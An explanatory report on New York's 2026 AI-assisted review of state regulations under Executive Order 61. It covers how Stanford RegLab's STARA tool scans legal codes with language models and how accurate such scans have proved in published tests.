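# New York's AI-Assisted Review of State Regulations

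## What New York ordered in July 2026

On July 8, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 61, which directs state agencies to review their regulations, fees, penalties, reports and boards and identify those that are outdated or burden people for little benefit. The order is part of EXPRESS NY (Expediting Processes and Regulations to Enable Streamlined Services), the program Hochul launched in February 2026 to simplify state rules and services. It began a phase of the program that her office calls the Regulatory Reset. PoliticsNY reported in *Hochul announces ‘regulatory reset’ aimed at reviewing state regulations* (2026) that the governor's office had already used artificial intelligence to search about 18 million words of legal text and had identified thousands of regulations for review.

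### Who is responsible for what

Governor Hochul's staff, known as the Executive Chamber, runs the program. At the February launch, she appointed an associate director of regulatory reform there to oversee the work, according to *Input Wanted*, from Finger Lakes Daily News. The Chamber's job notice, *Senior Policy Advisor for Regulatory Reform*, describes an advisor who reports to the associate director and helps manage the review with the Chamber's lawyers and the agencies. The advisor also hears complaints from developers, labor leaders, small-business groups and local officials, tracks progress, and uses AI to help analyze the rules. The job pays $115,000 to $130,000 and does not require a law degree, so the legal judgment has to come from counsel in the Chamber and the agencies.

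The agencies do the actual reviewing. Each one should know what its rules are for and has the legal power to change those it issued. The drawback is that each agency is judging its own work.

RegLab, the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab at Stanford University, supplied the search method. It is a research group, though PoliticsNY mistakenly described it as an AI tool. Its tool is STARA (Statutory Research Assistant), which looks for every provision in a legal code that meets a given description. Accounts of RegLab's role differ slightly. In a July 8 statement, which Stanford Law School published as *Cutting Red Tape* (2026), Daniel Ho, the law professor who directs RegLab, spoke of the governor's office "using the methods pioneered by Stanford RegLab" on the 18 million words. Stanford RegLab's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a partnership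 with New York, California and Maryland. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, went further and wrote that Hochul issued the order on the basis of RegLab's work. These accounts are broadly consistent if RegLab provided the method and some of the labor while the state took charge of the results. RegLab has no authority over the rules.

The governor's office said nonprofit organizations also took part in the AI work, according to PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI-Assisted Regulatory Overhaul to Cut Red Tape* (2026).

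An executive order binds agencies that answer to the governor, but it cannot require the Legislature to do anything. How much this limit matters depends on the kind of requirement an agency wants to remove.

### Statutes, regulations and internal policies

A statute is a law passed by the Legislature, and only the Legislature can repeal it. No agency could have repealed New York's ban on cutting hair on Sundays, for example. The ban remained law until 2021, when Governor Andrew Cuomo signed a bill to end it, as Buffalo Toronto Public Media reported in *New York repeals 'archaic and meaningless' law against cutting hair on Sundays* (2021). Even updating the wording of statutes takes a bill. A recent New York State Senate bill would remove outdated terms and provisions from many laws, including the judiciary law, the vehicle and traffic law and the workers' compensation law.

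A regulation, or rule, is a binding requirement that an agency issues under a statute. The agency can repeal it by following the procedure in the State Administrative Procedure Act (SAPA). One New York regulation required restaurants to get a special state permit before women could work after midnight. Assemblyman John Lemondes, a Republican, welcomed its removal in a statement on the New York State Assembly's site, *Lemondes Applauds Regulatory Rollbacks, Calls for Further Action*.

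A Labor Department notice of June 17, 2026, which Public Personnel Law reproduced in *New York State's Department of Labor reports its proposed Repealing Outdated* (2026), illustrates how regulations depend on statutes. The department proposed to repeal nine numbered parts of its regulations, along with several whole chapters and subchapters. As its authority, it cited section 21(11) of the Labor Law, under which the Legislature gave it power over these rules.

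An internal policy is weaker than either. It is guidance an agency writes on how it or the people it deals with should act, and the agency can usually withdraw it without repealing anything. New York still had guidelines for Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. *Regulatory Reforms Underway in New York*, an article by Macris and Oberfield (2026), who work at a law firm, gives these guidelines as its example of the superfluous policies that EXPRESS NY would rescind.

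People who have to comply with a requirement usually cannot tell whether it comes from a statute, a regulation or an agency practice. For example, a contractor who has to send three paper copies of a form to Albany may be following a law, a regulation, or instructions that a clerk wrote thirty years ago and nobody has looked at since. The nuisance is the same in each case, but removing it could take an act of the Legislature, a formal rule making, or an afternoon spent revising the instructions. An earlier New York State Senate report listed 2,219 specific burdens on business, each of which corresponded to a regulation, a section of law or an agency practice that had the same effect.

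That report also gives the usual figure for the size of the state's regulatory code, "more than 750,000 regulations". The figure dates from at least 2014, when WRVO cited it in *State report shows thousands of regulations impede New York businesses*. It is hard to reconcile with the 18 million words that the governor's office searched, because the average would be 24 words per regulation, and hardly any regulation is that short. The senators' figure may count single requirements, of which one regulation can contain dozens, or the 18 million words may be only part of the code. The two figures may also cover different mixtures of statutes and regulations.

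The word count is more useful for planning such a review because it can be converted into reading time. At 250 words a minute, one person could read 18 million words in 1,200 hours, or thirty working weeks. But it would be very hard to read legal prose at that speed while checking every provision against a list of questions, and to stay as careful in the last week as in the first.

### From fall 2025 to October 2026

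The review began in fall 2025, when Hochul directed agencies to check their operations for outdated or unnecessary rules. The agencies identified nearly 100 regulations and practices that they might reform or drop, Finger Lakes Daily News reported. Their ideas included ending certain fees for small businesses, renewing occupational licenses faster and putting paper applications online.

EXPRESS NY followed in mid-February 2026, along with a public website where, until April 3, anyone could suggest a rule to change. The state asked for suggestions on housing and infrastructure, small business, and access to services such as health care and child care. LeadingAge New York, an association of nonprofit care providers, passed this list on to its members.

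On June 15 Hochul announced the first 50 actions, at 22 agencies, according to Real Estate In-Depth's *Governor Announces 50 Reforms to Cut Red Tape* (2026). The governor counts both completed and planned changes as "actions," and an action need not repeal a regulation. Executive Order 61 came three weeks later. The New York Association of Towns supported it and described it as the program's next phase in *NYAOT Executive Director Issues Statement on EXPRESS NY Executive Order*. A second round of 75 actions at 17 agencies followed on October 21, according to *New York advances 75 reforms covering college costs, child care and business* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Hochul's list of 75 regs ripe for revision*, wrote cautiously that the governor was "advancing" these changes.

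The order cannot have produced the first 50 actions, because they came before Hochul signed it. Macris and Oberfield treat the order as formalizing what she had announced in June, which seems right. The AI search also came before the order, so it may have contributed to the June list, but the agencies already had nearly 100 candidates of their own.

Those nearly 100 candidates are changes that the agencies thought worth making. The thousands that came out of the search are rules that software marked because they fit a description, whether or not anyone would want to change them, and some will turn out to be rules that the state has good reason to keep. The gap between the two numbers therefore doesn't show that the agencies missed almost everything.

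Hochul was running for re-election against Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive, and announced the second round thirteen days before the vote. Macris and Oberfield suggest that the streamlining might raise her credibility with voters. The changes are still real, but a candidate has an interest in large round totals, which is a reason to look at what each action consists of before adding them up.

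### The instructions, group by group

The law firm Orrick gives the fullest account of the order in *New York governor directs agencies to review outdated regulations* (2026). The order's instructions fall into five groups.

**Filing and paperwork.** Agencies must review requirements to submit documents by mail or fax, supply several printed copies, use obsolete means of communication, pay by check, or sign in ink (a "wet" signature). They must also look for hearings and meetings that could become hybrid, with some people attending in person and others remotely, and for unnecessary notarization, in which a notary confirms the signer's identity. This group is the easiest to search for, since a rule that demands a fax will nearly always mention one. Agencies also give up the least by changing these requirements, because they still receive the same application by a different route. Notarization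 needs more care because it offers some protection against forgery.

**Compliance costs.** Agencies must review any regulatory requirement that adds significant costs for small businesses or individuals "without providing a clear public benefit". This is the broadest of the five instructions and the hardest to apply. The text of a regulation seldom includes its cost, and its benefit may be harm that never happens. A restaurant owner can calculate the annual cost of a fire-safety rule, but nobody can identify the customers it saved. People who bear a rule's cost also have a strong reason to complain, while those it protects may never have heard of it. An agency that relies on complaints will therefore tend to identify too many rules as lacking a clear benefit.

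**Fees and penalties.** The standard is that fee schedules and penalties should be fair, transparent and proportionate. Agencies must identify fines and fees that fall disproportionately on low-income residents or small businesses. They must also identify penalties they could reduce, waive for a first violation that was not willful, or replace with a cure period, during which the offender can fix the violation without paying a penalty. Where several agencies charge an applicant for the same action, they should look for ways to combine the fees.

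These changes can cost the state money, unlike a switch from fax to email. They may also weaken deterrence a little, since a business that expects a waiver for its first violation has less reason to check the rules beforehand. Excluding willful violations partly addresses that concern, but the agency then has to decide what the offender knew.

**Mandated reports** are those that a statute or regulation requires an agency to produce. Agencies must identify those that are no longer used, that duplicate others, or that they could consolidate. Software can find the requirement in the legal text, but someone has to ask whether anybody reads the report. The choice of whom to ask matters because legislatures often require reports to oversee the agency that writes them. An agency may sincerely consider such a report useless when a legislator or a journalist would not.

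Agencies must evaluate every board, council, task force and commission within their purview. They are to consider dissolving or reforming a body if it has not met recently, if it no longer serves the public interest, or if another body has taken over its functions. Agencies can tell from minutes and calendars whether a board has met, but not why it stopped. A board can fall idle because its job is done or because nobody filled the empty seats, and dissolving it is plainly right only in the first case.

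In Orrick's account, each of these is an instruction to review, identify or evaluate, and none repeals anything. A regulation that an agency flags stays in force until the agency completes the SAPA procedure. If a statute created the report, board or fee, the agency can only recommend that the Legislature change it. Press coverage of "eliminating" rules tends to omit this stage, which involves most of the work.

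It is unclear whether the agencies have a deadline or must report their findings. Orrick lists neither requirement. The Executive Chamber's job notice mentions a process to "coordinate and track progress", but that is a task for the governor's own staff. If there is no public timetable, outsiders will find it hard to tell an agency that has looked and found little from one that has barely looked. They would have to rely on the rounds of actions the governor chooses to announce and the notices agencies must publish when they propose to repeal a rule.

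### Better government or smaller government

Hochul has been consistent about the program's purpose. LI Life Politics' *State Seeks Ideas on How to Streamline Government* quotes her as saying at the February launch that Republicans in Washington "seek to gut government", while New York was strengthening it. She drew the same contrast in July, and PYMNTS noted that she presented the order as a way to make government more effective rather than to reduce its scope. She has also given a reason less related to Washington, telling the *New York Times* that "people have lost confidence in their state to be able to deliver," in remarks that Stanford HAI quoted.

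The order's contents mostly support her claim. Accepting an online form instead of a fax removes no protections, and requiring fewer reports that nobody reads gives staff more time for other work. The Chamber's job notice links the reforms to work the state wants to expand, such as affordable housing, universal child care and infrastructure. But the instruction on compliance costs supports her claim less clearly, because once an agency starts removing requirements whose benefit is uncertain, it becomes harder to tell better government from less government. The result will depend on how much evidence the agency asks for before it removes a rule.

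The administration also describes this as the largest regulatory review in state history, according to PYMNTS. That may well be true of the amount of text searched, since searching 18 million words would have been very laborious without software. Size could also mean the number of agencies taking part or the number of rules eventually repealed. Nobody could have tested the claim by the number of repeals in July, because the agencies had only just received their instructions.

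## How the AI scan of the legal text works

STARA cuts a legal code into short pieces and has a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, answer the same written question about each piece. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) gives the full design. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence of steps in a later test of the system.

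One New York provision can illustrate those steps. State law still requires the Board of Regents, which oversees education in New York, to report on actions against "subversive" teachers. Stanford RegLab describes this as a measure from the Red Scare, the anti-communist campaign of the early Cold War, and notes that the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional in 1967.

### Splitting the code and restoring the context

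Legal codes have many nested levels, such as titles, chapters, sections, subsections and paragraphs. One section of federal immigration law has eight levels within it. STARA first splits the text at every numbered or lettered provision, down to the smallest, and records which provisions sit above and below each one. For the US Code, it uses markup that the House of Representatives publishes. For codes without good markup, it looks for typical patterns, such as "(a)" followed by "(1)".

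The software then joins small neighboring items and divides long ones to make chunks of about 1,000 words. Surani and colleagues chose this size by experiment. Chunks under 100 words often gave the model too little information, and the model became unreliable on chunks over 2,000 words. At that 1,000-word size, the 18 million words New York searched would make about 18,000 chunks.

Splitting a statute can separate parts of the same sentence, because a sentence often begins in one numbered item and ends in another. Surani and colleagues give the example of a federal provision that consists of a phrase about "efficiencies or cost savings" from moving agencies into "the Corporation". The phrase has no main verb, so nobody reading it alone could tell whether it requires anything. Under the opening words, one level up, the President must send Congress a reorganization plan that covers these savings,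 among other things.

STARA therefore attaches up to four things to each chunk:

- the citation and the headings above it
- the definitions of any terms it uses
- the opening words of the sentence it belongs to, which lawyers call the chapeau
- any later text that changes its meaning, such as an exception

In the federal example, the definitions identify the Corporation as the US International Development Finance Corporation and name the congressional committees that must receive the plan.

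Many definitions apply only to part of a code. For example, one section of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms "for purposes of this Chapter 41". The software has to attach those definitions to every provision in Chapter 41 that uses the terms, and to none outside it. If it gets the boundary wrong, the model may reach the wrong answer even if it reads the provision itself correctly.

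The Regents provision would also need context from elsewhere in the law. If the duty to report were in a separate paragraph that referred only to measures the Regents had taken under the section, someone reading that paragraph alone would know that a report was due, but not that it was about disloyal teachers. STARA would attach the section heading, which gives the subject, and the definition of "subversive" if another section contained one.

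### Writing the question

The person running the search describes in ordinary language which provisions should count as matches. They can add examples of provisions that do and don't count, and they list the facts they want from each match. A language model helps turn these instructions into a longer set of criteria with several steps, which the scan applies to every chunk.

Defining what the scan should search for takes more legal judgment than it may seem. For example, a user searching for mandated reports has to decide whether to include a one-time report whose deadline passed in 1994, or a notice that an agency sends to a single applicant. The model applies the definition to the whole code, so a careless one produces the same mistake hundreds of times. The user can easily correct the definition by marking some of the first results as right or wrong, adding them to the instructions as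 examples, and running the search again.

A suitable question for the Regents provision would be "Does this provision require a state body to submit a report to the Legislature, the governor or another agency?" The facts to extract might be who writes the report, who receives it, how often it is due and what it covers.

### The keyword filter

Before the model reads anything, an optional filter removes chunks that contain none of a chosen set of words. The filter uses regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text, so one pattern can match "report", "reports" and "reporting". A language model suggests the patterns, and the user can change them.

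The filter saves computing time because the model reads perhaps a few thousand chunks instead of the whole code. But the model never reads the chunks that the filter removes, so it can't correct a mistaken removal or produce reasoning for a person to check. Afane and colleagues warn that filters can exclude valid provisions. A filter for "report" would keep the Regents provision if it used that word, but would drop one that required a board to "furnish the Legislature with an annual statement".

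Keyword searches have long missed relevant text. In the 1970s Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor, had students search the US Code for provisions that discriminated by sex. They used 59 keywords, and their report described the resulting list as "extensive, but not exhaustive" (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*). *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1985 study in which keyword searches retrieved only 20 percent of the relevant documents, because the searchers could not guess every way writers might express the same idea.

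STARA depends on keywords much less than those searches did. Its filter can be very broad because the model discards irrelevant chunks that get through. Surani and colleagues found that some broad patterns cut the cost substantially without losing relevant provisions. A user who doesn't want to risk missing any can enter the pattern ".*", which matches any text and so turns the filter off.

For a single state, turning the filter off seems the better choice. RegLab's search of San Francisco's 16 million words for city commissions took 20 minutes and cost about 86 cents in computing. Even if an unfiltered search cost a hundred times as much, it would be less than $100, far below the salaries of the people who will review the results. The filter makes more sense for research on all fifty states. Afane and colleagues tested 40 types of question on the states' unemployment insurance laws in eight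 batches, with one filter for each batch.

### Testing each provision

The model receives each remaining chunk with its attached context and the written criteria. It assesses whether the provision matches the criteria, explains its assessment and extracts the requested facts. Surani and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA-3.3, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but the design works with any sufficiently capable model. It is unclear which model New York used.

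The user gets a report that lists both the matches and the rejected provisions, with the model's reasoning for each. The software takes the citations from the legal code and attaches them before the model reads anything. This is an advantage over a chatbot that writes its own citations and may invent a statute. STARA's model can still misread a provision, but a reviewer can look it up and see the mistake.

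For the Regents provision, the report would show a match, name the Board of Regents as the body that has to report, and give the subject as action against subversive teachers. It would probably not mention the 1967 ruling, because the question was whether the provision requires a report, and the code that STARA searches doesn't include court opinions. A language model may well have learned about such a well-known case in training, and might mention it if someone asked whether the provision was still valid. But that knowledge can't be relied on for a minor state court ruling, or for a program that quietly ended in 1983.

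The best reason to remove this provision therefore has to come from a person, or from a separate search of court decisions. Ho and colleagues likewise say that STARA finds provisions that may be relevant but does not determine whether anyone should repeal or amend them.

The list also needs tidying before anyone counts it, because STARA does not merge duplicates. A report that three sections mention can appear three times. One section can also require several reports. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* gives the federal result as more than 11,000 reporting mandates in 6,814 sections. Either number could fairly describe how much STARA found, but the first is over 60 percent larger, so a claim that a scan found "thousands" of something is unclear unless it states the unit.

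### Why not ask a chatbot?

Chatbots are poorly suited to finding every New York law that requires a report, though asking one would be much less work. A chatbot might search the web, read some pages and summarize what it found, which is fine for someone who wants a few good sources. But it stops once it has enough for an acceptable answer, and the user can't see which sources it didn't read. When Surani and colleagues asked research tools from OpenAI and Google for every criminal offense in the US Code, the better of the two returned 282 provisions, compared with STARA's 1,983.

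Those tools date from around the start of 2025, and newer ones can search for longer. A current AI agent might write its own program to go through a code one provision at a time, which is STARA's method, but it would still have to handle the definitions and broken sentences.

Many legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software selects the passages that seem closest in meaning to a question and gives only those to the model. If a code contains 3,000 reporting requirements and the software passes on only the top 50 passages, the model will miss nearly all the requirements, however capable it is. The software may also select the wrong passages. For the federal provision about the Corporation, a general-purpose RAG system retrieved the item before it and a nearby paragraph about consulting Congress, but not the opening words that explain what the provision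 does. When Surani and colleagues tried selecting passages by meaning instead of with the keyword filter, they found some matches but missed many of the less typical ones.

Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes STARA's alternative as "batch annotation followed by aggregation". The model makes a separate decision on each provision, and the software then collects the decisions. With the filter off, 18,000 chunks should produce 18,000 decisions, and a reviewer can open any rejected chunk to see why the model rejected it.

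Because the model considers each chunk more or less by itself, it is much better suited to a question like "Does this provision create a board?" than to finding two boards that do the same job, or three agencies that charge an applicant for the same thing. Executive Order 61 asks agencies to look for both kinds of overlap. To find them, someone has to build the full list first and then compare its entries. STARA has a further stage that can organize and analyze the results, which may help, but any such comparison needs its own checks.

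### Questions the text can answer

The scan works best on questions that can be answered from the provision and its context, such as "Does this provision require delivery by fax?" Two lawyers who read the same provision would nearly always agree on the answer, and a clearer definition would usually settle any disagreement. For instance, the definition should cover rules that allow only mail or fax, but not rules that also allow email. A search for wet signatures has to catch rules that require an "original signature" without mentioning ink.

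Orrick reports that agencies are to consider dissolving boards that no longer serve the public interest. The text of the law will give a board's purpose, members and duties, but not what it did last year or whether anyone still relies on it. Even with all of those facts, two well-informed people could disagree about whether the board serves the public interest, because they might care about different parts of the public.

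A language model asked this question will still produce a decision and a plausible paragraph of reasons for each of the 18,000 chunks, in the same format as its answers about faxes. A busy reviewer couldn't tell from the format that the answers about faxes come from the text while these are largely guesswork.

"Outdated" lies somewhere in between. Ho and colleagues point out that keyword searches cannot find outdated provisions in general, because these provisions share no particular words. Age is a poor guide too, because the core of the federal Administrative Procedure Act has hardly changed since 1946 and agencies follow it every day.

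A language model can do better here because it can apply some knowledge of the world to the text. San Francisco's code requires people under 21 to have a parent's written consent to get a library card. None of those words is archaic, but a capable model should flag the provision because 20-year-olds are adults. The same code requires workers on public works contracts to be citizens, which probably violates a federal law against citizenship discrimination. A model could catch that only if the federal law were in its training data or its prompt.

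Reviewers looking for outdated provisions would do better to ask several narrow questions than one broad one. They could ask whether a provision names an agency that no longer exists, sets a deadline that has passed, or depends on a technology that hardly anyone uses. A yes to any of these won't prove that the provision is useless, but it gives a person a specific reason to look at it. In San Francisco, RegLab helped reviewers in this way by giving them the dates of provisions and signs of outdated language.

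### What New York scanned

It is unclear which texts made up New York's 18 million words. In the July 8 statement published by Stanford Law School, Daniel Ho called them "18M words of legalese", which could mean statutes, regulations or both.

There is good reason to think the scanned text included statutes. Stanford RegLab says STARA supports the US Code, federal regulations, San Francisco's municipal code and the statutes of all fifty states. State regulations are not on the list, although the lab can add other codes if their text is well structured. The New York Times' *Fax and Telegram?* (2026) reports that Ho was already reviewing mandated reports, councils and task forces across the country when New York approached him. That research covers 500 million words of state statutes, an average of 10 million per state, so 18 million is a plausible size for a large state's statutes, but it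 is equally plausible for a large state's regulations.

Other evidence suggests that the AI searched regulations. PoliticsNY reported that the search had identified "thousands of regulations", and the order is mainly about regulations. But journalists often use "regulation" to mean any official requirement.

Zoe Jacobs, the director of regulatory reform and delivery in the governor's office, gave the most specific account in a statement to Stanford RegLab. Jacobs called the tool "instrumental" and said it turned legal text into datasets that agency staff can use to review mandated reports. Jacobs did not credit it with finding fax rules, excessive fees or costly regulations. The state may have used AI for those as well, perhaps with help from the participating nonprofit groups, but mandated reports are the only use that both the state and RegLab clearly describe.

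If most of the flagged provisions are in statutes, the main product of the scan is a list of requests to the Legislature.

Governor Hochul made a much broader claim in a July 2026 interview on *Odd Lots*, a Bloomberg podcast, saying that her team was using AI "to analyze every single rule, regulation, [and] policy", as quoted in The Verge's *New York governor says she’s using AI to analyze ‘every single rule’*. The interview was mainly about her one-year moratorium on large new data centers. Bloomberg's chapter list includes a segment of about a minute on examples of AI and regulation reform, which leaves little room for detail on methods.

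"Every single" is hard to take literally, at least for policies. Agencies keep their internal policies in manuals, memos and web pages, and no single code contains them all. The state would have had to collect them before scanning them, and neither Ho nor Jacobs mentions that it did. Hochul's claim about rules and regulations could be true if the 18 million words include the whole regulatory code.

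Her examples also don't show whether AI found the rules. According to The Verge, they included a $25 fee for taking a dog hunting and the permit for working after midnight. (The Verge says the permit applies to pregnant people, while Assemblyman Lemondes said it applies to women.) AI may have found these rules, but an agency or a member of the public could also have suggested them, since both were sending in suggestions well before July.

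Hochul also said that the review "probably would have taken five years at the staff level". This seems to be a rough guess, but it's within reason. Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, roughly eight times as long as a straight read-through, which leaves reasonable time to check each provision and write down the results. However, this assumes a single reader, and a team of ten would need only six months. The scan also saves time only on the search. Somebody still has to find out whether each flagged report, fee or board is worth keeping, and the scan adds to that work by producing more candidates.

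### The Bores scan of New York's statutes

An earlier, separate AI search of New York law is easy to confuse with the governor's because both have a Stanford connection. Assemblyman Alex Bores, a Democrat, worked with former Stanford researchers to run all of the state's laws through an AI tool called MESA. According to the commentary *Steamboats and telegraphs?*, the tool answered four questions about each provision, starting with whether it was obsolete and whether it was impossible or nonsensical to enforce. It is unclear which language model MESA runs on.

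Like STARA's approach, this one tests every provision against written questions. But a search for mandated reports looks for a type of provision and leaves the question of its value for later, whereas Bores asked the tool directly about obsolescence. That is more ambitious and produces a list much closer to what a legislator wants, but each result needs closer review because the tool makes more of the judgment.

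The published examples vary in how convincing they are. Section 10-B of the General Business Law requires many international money transfers to go by steamboat. A model can tell from the text and some general knowledge that this requirement is obsolete, and few people would disagree.

Old legal categories sometimes survive because later laws build on them. The Transportation Corporations Law's rules for "telegraph companies" also sound obsolete, but if another statute applies them to telephone or cable companies, repealing them could do some damage. A tool that read the provision without its cross-references would miss that.

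Section 203-B of the Labor Law requires many elevators to have chairs. The commentary calls this absurd, and it is absurd for an elevator with buttons. But if the chair is meant for an operator who works there all day, the rule still protects operators in buildings that employ them. A sensible reform might narrow the rule instead of repealing it.

Bloomberg Government's *NY Business Group Pushing AI Effort To Scrub Old Regulatory Laws* (2025) gives the best indication of how much the search found, referring to "thousands of outdated laws". This figure is separate from the "thousands of regulations" from the governor's review. Adding the two together would be a mistake because the searches used different tools and questions and, if both covered the state's statutes, will have flagged some of the same provisions.

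Bloomberg Government also reported that the Business Council of New York State, a trade group, was backing the effort and considered the laws unfriendly to business. Unfriendliness to business was not one of the tests Bores gave the tool. A law can be obsolete without costing businesses money, as the steamboat rule presumably is, and businesses can dislike a law that is working as the Legislature intended. Bores put his proposed repeals into a bill, A9423, which is dated December 19, 2025, on the New York State Senate's legislative site, about two months before Hochul launched EXPRESS NY.

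## How accurate the scan is and how to check it

A scan can flag provisions that don't meet the description and miss others that do. Precision is the share of flagged provisions that meet the description. Recall is the share of provisions meeting the description that the scan flags. Suppose a code contains 100 reporting requirements. If a scan for them flags 120 provisions and 90 of those are reporting requirements, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%.

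A wrong flag wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A missed provision is usually worse, because nobody looks at it and it stays in force. Surani and colleagues therefore care more about recall. An agency with few staff also has to worry about precision, since reviewers who keep opening wrong flags may start to skim.

### STARA's first test

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three searches for which people had already compiled lists. The House Clerk publishes a list of reports that federal agencies owe Congress. Researchers at the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center compiled a list of federal crimes in 2019, and San Francisco's City Attorney had a list of city commissions.

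| Search | Already listed | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Congress (sections of law) | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

These are very good results, but the precision figures are less exact than they look. For each search, the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen flagged provisions by hand. If 48 out of 50 are correct, the true precision could plausibly be from about 86% to over 99%. For the 6,814 sections that STARA flagged as requiring reports, 96% precision would mean about 270 wrong flags and 86% would mean about 950.

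To estimate recall for reports and crimes, the researchers took the existing list, removed provisions that had expired or moved, and counted how many of the remaining sections STARA had flagged. They then read every apparent miss and dropped those that didn't belong on the list. A section counted as found if STARA flagged at least one match in it, even if the section required three reports.

This method assumes that people and STARA tend to miss different provisions. If both overlook the oddly worded ones, the test overstates recall. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that this problem can arise because both people and STARA use keyword filters. It seems most serious for the list of crimes, whose compilers had searched for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". STARA found nearly all the crimes with typical wording, but nobody knows how many unusually worded ones both searches missed.

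The scan should be judged against human reviewers rather than perfection, though, because people miss a lot too. Two San Francisco employees spent about two hours looking for commissions in the city's Administrative Code. One found 21 of the 35 known to be there, and the other found 30.

The researchers also removed parts of STARA to see what each contributed. With plain text and basic instructions, the model still had 99% recall on federal crimes, but its precision was only 58% because it mistook similar provisions, such as civil penalties, for crimes. Better instructions raised precision to 76%, and adding the surrounding parts of each sentence raised it to 96%.

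STARA was weaker at extracting facts. It had to extract the prohibited behavior, severity and penalty for each crime, and all three were complete and correct in only 76% of the sampled provisions. An entry in New York's datasets of mandated reports could similarly identify a requirement correctly but give the wrong recipient or due date. Those facts are probably easier to extract than a criminal penalty, but reviewers should check them against the law before relying on them.

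### A harder test on unemployment law

About half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws, and the department publishes the results in about 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, used these tables to build LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions with known answers. One question is whether a state lets people have state income tax withheld from their unemployment benefits.

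Hariri and Ho gave the questions to five general models, along with passages that retrieval software had selected from state codes. The models reached an F1 score of about 0.67. F1 combines precision and recall, and it is low if either is low. In one case, Google's Gemini wrongly reported a difference between two nearly identical definitions of an employer. Both depend on employing someone on 20 days, each in a different week, but Gemini gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks.

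The five models included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which were small and cheap even then. Current models would probably do better, so the score is weak evidence of what a chatbot can do in late 2026.

Afane and colleagues then tested STARA and two commercial products on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best general model with retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% |
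| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, with a corrected answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Accuracy here is the share of all questions a system answered correctly. Of the two commercial products, Westlaw AI answered yes far too often, giving 596 wrong yes answers, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it was supposed to find.

Afane and colleagues give two different F1 scores, 0.67 and 0.73, for a program that answers yes to everything. Neither the general models nor the commercial products beat the lower score, but STARA scored 0.81.

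The comparison was somewhat unfair to Westlaw AI, which accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that the other systems received. Lexis+ AI accepted the full text but was inconsistent. On 24 questions, half its answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

### How 83% became 92%

In 181 cases, STARA's answer was yes and the Labor Department's was no, and the test at first counted STARA as wrong. Afane and colleagues looked up the law in each case and found that in 135 of them STARA was right and the department's lawyers had missed the provisions.

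In California, for example, the department listed financial hardship as the only reason the state can let people keep overpaid benefits. The statute also allows this when the person was not at fault and recovering the money would be "against equity and good conscience", or when an employer induced the overpayment. The lawyers may have missed such provisions because states use different words for the same idea, or put the relevant text in a definition.

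The 92% is probably closer to the truth than the 83%, but the researchers rechecked only STARA's apparent errors to get it. If STARA and the department both overlooked a provision, the test still counts STARA as correct because the two agreed.

The 92% also isn't comparable with the commercial products' scores, which were graded against the uncorrected key. STARA still wins easily when all the scores are uncorrected. Each of the 135 corrections changed an answer from no to yes. Westlaw AI answered yes to most questions, so the corrected key would raise its score too, by as much as eight percentage points. Afane and colleagues checked its supposedly wrong yes answers on only three types of question, and 5 out of 47 turned out to be right.

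STARA's developers helped test it. Daniel Ho, who directs RegLab, is an author of both STARA papers and the paper that introduced LaborBench. The corrections may still be right, and anyone can look up the California statute. But some corrections involve judgment, such as treating a Minnesota training program as equivalent to the self-employment assistance the question asked about. A recheck by outside lawyers who didn't know which answer was STARA's would be more convincing.

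### The mistakes STARA made

After the corrections, 46 wrong yes answers remained, and the researchers attributed 44 of them to faulty reasoning. In one case, STARA wrongly answered yes to whether Michigan can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The statute it cited lets the state share information with the federal department that runs food stamps, but it doesn't authorize deductions.

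Many of the 44 involved rules that had expired but were still in the code. For example, STARA listed Michigan as calculating benefits from a worker's average weekly wage after tax, but that method applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The question hadn't specified whether expired rules should count, and in a search for outdated law the same provision would be a useful result.

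Exceptions can also mislead. If Utah overpays someone through its own error, it can't recover its attorney fees, but the person still has to repay the benefits. Someone who read only the exception might think Utah forgives the debt. Afane and colleagues found that all the systems they tested had trouble with exceptions.

The other two wrong yes answers cited the law of the wrong state. A scan of New York alone can't make that mistake.

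STARA also missed some laws. Two questions accounted for 24 of its 69 misses, and one was whether people can collect benefits while looking only for part-time work. States word this rule in many ways, and the keyword filter sometimes removed it before it reached the model. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule comes only from regulations or agency policy, which STARA didn't search in this test.

### What the tests leave open for New York

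Neither the governor's office nor RegLab appears to have published an error rate for New York's scan. The published counts of words searched and regulations identified don't show how many flags were correct or how much the scan missed.

STARA's result on reports to Congress is the best available guide, since New York also used the tool for mandated reports. If the state searched its statutes with a careful definition, precision and recall above 90% seem likely. This assumes that New York's code is about as easy to split up as the federal one, and that the state used a model at least as good as the one tested.

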